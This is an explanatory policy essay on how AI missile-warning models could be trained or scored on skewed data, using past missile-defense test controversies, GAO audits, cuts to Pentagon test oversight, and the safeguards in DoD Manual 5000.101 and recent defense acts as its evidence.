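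Interceptor tests do not necessarily supply data to warning systems. Boeing's 1997 sensor observed a warhead and decoys in space for about a minute, whereas warning satellites mostly detect the heat of rocket engines. There is no evidence that signals from the 1984 or 1997 flights reached a warning model. The tests therefore can't show that old data have contaminated new systems. They can serve as a precedent only if warning programs resemble the interceptor programs, and showing that requires evidence about the warning programs themselves.

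The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes simpler forms of AI as already in use in areas that include early-warning sensors.

The best evidence about their incentives is GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit of the Space Development Agency. The agency, whose motto is Latin for "always faster", plans to put at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, at a cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. GAO found that the agency overestimated how ready some critical technologies were and reported milestones that did not reflect the risks to its schedule. Military commands that will depend on the satellites said they had too little insight into how the agency set its requirements.

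These findings resemble the missile-defense record in that the overestimates made the program look better than it was. But the auditors examined schedules, costs and requirements, and reported no skewed sensor data. They also found that the agency awarded new contracts every two years regardless of how the satellites performed. A company in that position has less reason to find faults in its satellites, but it also has less reason than Boeing had in 1997 to make its results look better.

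Pressure now also comes from the top of the department. In a January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, told its chief AI office to measure how fast new AI systems reach users. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. The department also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". So there is good evidence that the incentives are similar, but not that they have already skewed warning data.

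### What real launches can and cannot check

The best objection to the precedent is that warning sensors see many real launches. In July 2025, a general said the unit responsible for missile warning had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years, according to the U.S. Space Force. American testers did not run most of those launches, so they could not make the missiles brighter or launch them only in good weather. If a warning model did badly on common missiles, operators would probably find out within weeks, whereas the interceptor programs had no comparable check.

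This objection largely defeats the argument as it applies to common missiles, but not as it applies to unusual ones. Before a 2022 satellite launch, a Space Force colonel described new threats as dimmer and faster burning, according to CBS News' *Space Force early warning satellite launched into orbit*. The defense analyst Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI handles novelty so badly that it would probably fail in a nuclear crisis.

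Suppose a model monitors 5,000 real launches, of which only 25 are of a new, dimmer kind. It misses 10 of those 25 and nothing else, so it detects 99.8 percent of all launches. If half the missiles in an attack were of the new kind, it would detect only about 80 percent. The operators would have had good reason to trust the model after thousands of launches, but very little information about how well it detects the new missiles.

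### People and a second kind of sensor

A kill vehicle has to choose its target by itself in about a minute, but a warning goes to people, who can compare satellite and radar data. This makes a single faulty model less dangerous, especially if it raises a false alarm, which an operator can check against another sensor.

Human checking is a weaker protection against a missed launch, because the operator may not know there is anything to check. People can also become worse at checking. CNA lists misplaced trust in AI, unskilled use, loss of skill and shorter decision times among the human problems that AI could bring to nuclear operations.

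A second sensor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a satellite model and a radar model each miss 1 percent of launches. Both will miss the same launch once in 10,000 launches if their mistakes are independent, but once in 100 if they miss all the same launches because their developers left the same unfamiliar missile out of the training data. Real systems should fall in between. Heat and radar echoes are physically different, so a fault in one set of recordings need not affect the other, but both teams may simulate enemy missiles from the same intelligence estimates.

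### Whether outsiders would notice

The experiments on radar images of vehicles support the premise that a model can hide skew in its training data, but the skew stays hidden only while the test data are skewed the same way. It therefore matters more whether someone outside the program can test the model on other data than whether anyone can understand its inner workings.

The Pentagon's operational test office is the natural candidate, but it has lost much of its capacity. A May 2025 memo cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, according to Albon. *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* (Bertrand) reported that the order came shortly after the office put Golden Dome on its oversight list. By October, the office had dropped 94 of the 251 programs it oversaw, including several space and missile-defense efforts, according to *Lawmakers press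 Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left staff with too many programs, some in fields they did not know. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

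The separate office that oversees the responsible use of military AI is also understaffed. By February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department counted 378 uses of AI at that time, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. The premise that outside checks are weak is therefore the best supported of the five. They are weak mostly because they lack staff and access. The test office still has legal authority over major programs.

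### Which way a warning program would err

An interceptor program gains when its system appears to hit the target, so it is easy to predict which way pressure will push its results. The direction is harder to predict for a warning program, which can either miss an attack or report one that isn't happening. According to GAO, the Defense Department calls missile warning a "no-fail mission" and wants warnings to be timely, continuous and unambiguous. Continuous coverage favors a sensitive system that reports anything suspicious, while unambiguous warnings favor a strict one that reports only clear signs of an attack.

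Suppose developers test the same model at two settings on 100 real launches and 10,000 harmless events. Recall is the share of real launches that the model catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real:

| Setting | Launches caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 400 | 99% | 20% |
| Strict | 90 | 20 | 90% | 82% |

A manager who reports only precision can make the model look four times better by choosing the strict setting, but the model then misses ten launches instead of one. One who reports only recall will choose the sensitive setting, which gives operators 20 times as many false alarms.

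The right setting depends on how bad each mistake would be. If *p* is the probability that a signal is a real attack, *M* the cost of missing an attack and *F* the cost of a false alarm, an alarm is worth raising when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. This means that

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing an attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should raise the alarm whenever the estimated probability of an attack is above 1 percent. But managers hear about false alarms every day and may never see a missed attack. If this leads them to treat a miss as only nine times as bad, they will set the threshold at 10 percent. The true ratio is uncertain, because a false alarm that led to retaliation could be as disastrous as a missed attack.

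The Space Force's false-track project is the clearest public example of pressure to reduce false alarms. Other programs may face the opposite pressure. The Space Development Agency is building its satellites partly because current ones have trouble detecting hypersonic weapons, so its contractors have reason to show that their sensors miss very little.

The precedent is a better guide to errors in the reported scores than to the model's own mistakes. Dropping faint launches from a test raises recall, and dropping confusing harmless events, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds, raises precision. Either omission makes the program look good, much as removing decoys did in the missile tests. An auditor can therefore expect pressure to inflate the scores, but has to measure missed launches and false alarms separately to learn which mistake the model tends to make.

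### Safeguards and the current rules

The most detailed US rule on testing military AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December. Such manuals set requirements for programs, according to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center. The manual explicitly covers missile defense systems. It focuses on models that learn from labeled examples, a natural way to build a warning model, and excludes generative AI.

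Each failure in the missile tests suggests a safeguard, and the manual requires part of each one:

| Past failure | Safeguard | What the manual requires |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing waived most of its requirements before the 1997 flight, and the contractors changed which seconds they analyzed | Fix the passing score and the rules for leaving out data before the test | Performance measures and test plans, but no explicit ban on changing them after a result |
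| The 1997 result used a third of the signals, and reviewers worked from processed data | Keep the raw data and let reviewers use them | Access to training data and records of how developers prepared them, but no explicit duty to keep raw recordings |
| Reviewers borrowed the contractors' inputs | Have an outside body hold the test cases | A separate test set that developers never receive |
| The department did not tell Congress about the brighter target in 1984 | Disclose anything that makes a test easier | Records of the data's limits and of which data are simulated, but no duty to tell Congress |

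The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) favors revising measures as an AI system develops, because a good technical score may not mean good performance in the field. Developers can do this and still fix the criteria before each test if they revise the measures only between tests and keep reporting the old measure beside the new one. Readers can then see whether the model improved or only the measure changed.

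Keeping raw data depends partly on satellite design. The older warning satellites send raw data to the ground along with the events they detect on board, according to the U.S. Space Force. The Space Development Agency's satellites will turn images into missile tracks in orbit and send down the tracks. If nobody saves the images, reviewers can't look for launches that the onboard software missed, and later models will learn from records with the same gaps. The manual leaves general data management to a broader rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024).

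The separate test set is the manual's strongest safeguard. It must resemble real operations, include new kinds of examples, and have "no common instance" with the data that developers use. That wording would still allow near-identical images of the same launch to appear in both sets. The manual also allows the test set to consist entirely of simulated data. If the model's designers also supplied the simulation, the model would be tested against their own idea of an attack.

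Military test organizations share custody of this set with a "trusted agent" whom the program's manager helps to appoint. Both are outside the company that built the model but inside the Defense Department. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centers, and suggest MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as one possible home. The 1997 dispute is a reason for caution, since Lincoln Laboratory scientists were among the reviewers who relied on the contractors' inputs. Outside testers need their own data to avoid the same problem.

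The manual requires testers to try data poisoning and to plan for poisoning that is "inadvertent or malicious". On paper, then, the department already accepts that bad data can arise without an enemy, and that defending against enemies is not enough.

Programs may not have to follow the manual. The January 2026 strategy lists testing among the "blockers" to faster use of AI and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The manual is department policy, so the board could presumably waive much of it, though that doesn't mean it has done so for a warning model. The Department of War also ordered its AI office to align existing AI guidance with the strategy, so the manual itself may change.

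Congress has passed firmer but narrower rules. One section of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a security policy for military AI that addresses data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorized access, according to Legis1, and these are mostly threats from outsiders. Another, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), sets a deadline of June 2027 for a standard method of assessing AI models and January 2028 for an assessment of all major AI systems.

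That second rule could miss a warning model, because a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A model used by a few crews of operators might have too few users to qualify, even if its alerts could reach the president. The assessment team is led by the chief AI office, which must speed up deployment under the January strategy. The law does not list the operational test office as a member of the team. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed the deadline for setting up the team.

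A Senate committee's draft of the next defense act would put testing criteria for autonomous weapons and military AI into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request, however, would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would also create a record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. For warning models, the record would be most useful if it included launches that the software missed and another sensor caught, since operators are least likely to notice those mistakes on their own.
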